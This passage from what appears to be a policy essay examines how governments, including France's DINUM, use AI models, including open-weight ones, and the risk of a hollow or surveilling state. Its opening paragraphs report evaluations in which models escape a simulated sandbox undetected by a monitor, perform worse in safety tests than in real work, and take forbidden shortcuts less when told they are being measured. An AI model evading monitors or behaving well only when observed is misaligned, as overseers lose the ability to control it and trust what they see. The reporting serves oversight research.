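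In another experiment, AISI told models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what software can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. With its usual safeguards switched off, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off the monitor 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor did better on harder escapes, catching nearly all of those that needed the most complicated steps.

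A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests with their behavior in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did change the results, and a correct description moved them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

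peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a change that would flatter a model. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after a line in the instructions said that the task measured agents' behavior. For the previous version, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and its author calls it tentative. It fits Hsu and Arnesen's result, though, since the added line told the model what the test was about.

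Most of this evidence comes from tests of AI agents on long or security-related tasks, so it may not apply to a system that reads payslips. A benefits office can also avoid much of the problem by auditing decisions the system has already made on real claims, since the system was not being tested when it made them. The problem remains for trials before launch and for reruns in which an edited file looks artificial. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats auditing before launch, monitoring during use and investigating incidents as separate parts of oversight, and an agency would be unwise to rely only on the first.

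### Downloading a model

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download, run and build on the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how close these models come to the best proprietary ones. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers keeps residual control over updates and can store every version to rerun later. No vendor can suddenly withdraw the model, which removes one difficulty of switching. But the weights don't show what data the developer used or why the model gives a particular answer.

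The loss in quality is now fairly small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the leading open-weight models on December 3, 2026, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average gap of about four months since January 2026. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the best existing models could be larger.

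A delay of three or six months should matter little for most claims work, because a model that could read a payslip correctly in September still can in December. It matters more for defending against cyberattacks, because an attacker may have the newer model.

Model size is a bigger obstacle. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, an agency would need three terabytes of fast memory just to load the model. A small agency would probably rent the computers, and so depend on a cloud company instead of a model vendor. This dependence is less of a problem if several companies rent out suitable machines. Alternatively, the agency could choose a smaller model and accept weaker results on hard cases.

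Downloading a model doesn't make it easier to test either. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models do.

### France's state-run assistant

France has adapted open-weight models for its civil service. The government's digital directorate, DINUM, built early versions of its chatbot Albert on models from the French company Mistral and from Meta. These versions are listed on AgentPublic, the French administration's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They have 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, so they are hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tax administration adapted models of the same sizes to summarize parliamentary amendments.

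DINUM does this with few people. It has 250 staff in total and a budget of about €55 million, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. They also run a government network, an official login service and an open-data site, so only some of them can work on AI. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, by three French inspectorates (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), puts DINUM's spending commitments on AI at €8.7 million for 2023 to 2025, or less than €3 million a year.

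Even this work isn't purely in-house. beta.gouv.fr, the DINUM program that helps public bodies build digital services, includes contractors in its community. Government departments committed €26.2 million over the same three years. They built separate tools for the same general tasks, such as summarizing and translating, and shared little. The inspectorates recommend that administrations pool computing power and keep a map of projects to avoid duplication.

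Between December 2025 and June 2026, DINUM tested a newer assistant with 10,000 licenses. DITP, the government's public transformation directorate, surveyed testers in the finance and justice ministries for its evaluation, *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026). About 65% would recommend the assistant to a colleague, and 56% used tools such as ChatGPT less often at work because of it. But 57% thought other generative AI met their needs better.

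DITP also ran an experiment in which 33 volunteers did one task with the assistant and another without it. Two independent markers graded the results out of 20.

| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Grade without AI | Grade with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a chain of emails | 21 minutes | 19 minutes | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summarizing a six-page document | 33 minutes | 28 minutes | 14.15 | 15.43 |

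The gains are modest, and DITP warns against applying them to the whole civil service. The groups were so small that differences between them could account for some of the gains. The experiment also compared the assistant with no AI, so it doesn't measure how much quality the French state gives up by not buying a commercial product. DITP doesn't name the underlying model, so the results are evidence about a state-run service rather than about open-weight models in particular.

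In the final survey, 46% of testers in the finance ministries named lost knowledge or skills as a risk. One manager said the assistant saved no time because everything still needed checking. Owning the assistant doesn't prevent such effects, which DITP calls "debts", meaning problems that don't appear when an agency first saves time but emerge later as extra supervision, weaker skills or dependence.

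### Can a state own its AI and still be hollow?

A government that runs its own AI model can still be hollow, although the usual definition covers only governments that have third parties do their work. Suppose a benefits office owns its model and employs three engineers to maintain it, but has nobody left who can decide a disability claim. The office couldn't recognize a wrong refusal and would have to stop work if the model failed. An office that bought its AI from a vendor but kept 25 caseworkers and two people to test the system would be much less hollow, because it could catch mistakes and demand corrections.

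*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defines a state's ability as its practical power to use, understand, inspect, contest, enforce and adapt. Downloading a model gives a state the first of these powers, but the other five depend largely on its staff.

They go further and argue that a state that governs with algorithms but depends on privately controlled computing, data and connectivity has secured neither ability nor legitimacy. That seems too strong, because almost every government would fail this test, including one that only rents servers it could easily replace. The degree of dependence and what the agency could still do if a supplier left both matter.

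Governments can also build expertise without owning a model. AISI, which describes itself as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research, tests private companies' models. A benefits office would still need its own caseworkers, though such a team can supplement them.

### Rebuilding capacity

The hopeful view is that AI could give governments back some of the capacity they lost to contractors. Dunleavy and Margetts describe how Britain's Government Digital Service and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency brought digital skills back into government after years of outsourcing. AI could speed this up by letting a small team do work that once needed a large supplier. Cunéo and colleagues report that administrations already see gains, particularly in coding and document management, and list lower spending on external services as a possible saving. A ministry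 that pays a firm to maintain its old software might instead maintain it with AI and a few of its own programmers.

Some French services have also become faster. In the Services publics + program, staff who use AI document search to answer users cut the average response time from 19 days to three. In the town of Plaisir, which uses chatbots, the share of missed calls to municipal services fell from 55% to 8%. Other changes may have contributed to these before-and-after differences, but the figures show that the public received better service, which savings on contracts alone would not show.

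A better model adds little capacity if the agency can't act on its output. Bullock and colleagues cite a study of a tax department whose model flagged firms as fraudulent. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for tracking and acting on such warnings.

Their larger argument concerns AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while the state and society keep each other in check. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. An "absent Leviathan" is a state that can no longer effectively govern companies and other groups with powerful AI. Refusing to use AI can therefore weaken a government too. A benefits office might face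 this problem on a small scale if claimants and their advisers sent it thousands of AI-written appeals that it had to answer by hand.

The opposite danger is a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI to watch and control people. The hollow state literature contains little about this because its subject is governments that can do too little. Staff costs used to limit surveillance. If an official needs ten minutes to read one person's messages, checking a million people takes about 100 officials a year, and some of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. A government with its own model could do the same work with a handful of staff and no vendor to object.

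The records that make AI easier to audit add to this danger. A full log of every claim lets an auditor find a wrong refusal, but it also records the illnesses, debts and family troubles of everyone who applied. Dunleavy and Margetts note that liberal democracies give state agencies only selective access to the data people generate on digital platforms, because of well-founded fears of "big brother". Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-enhancing technology and meaningful human oversight. A benefits office could apply both to its logs by hiding names from auditors who don't need them, deleting files after the period for appeals and audits, and requiring a court order before the police can search the rest.
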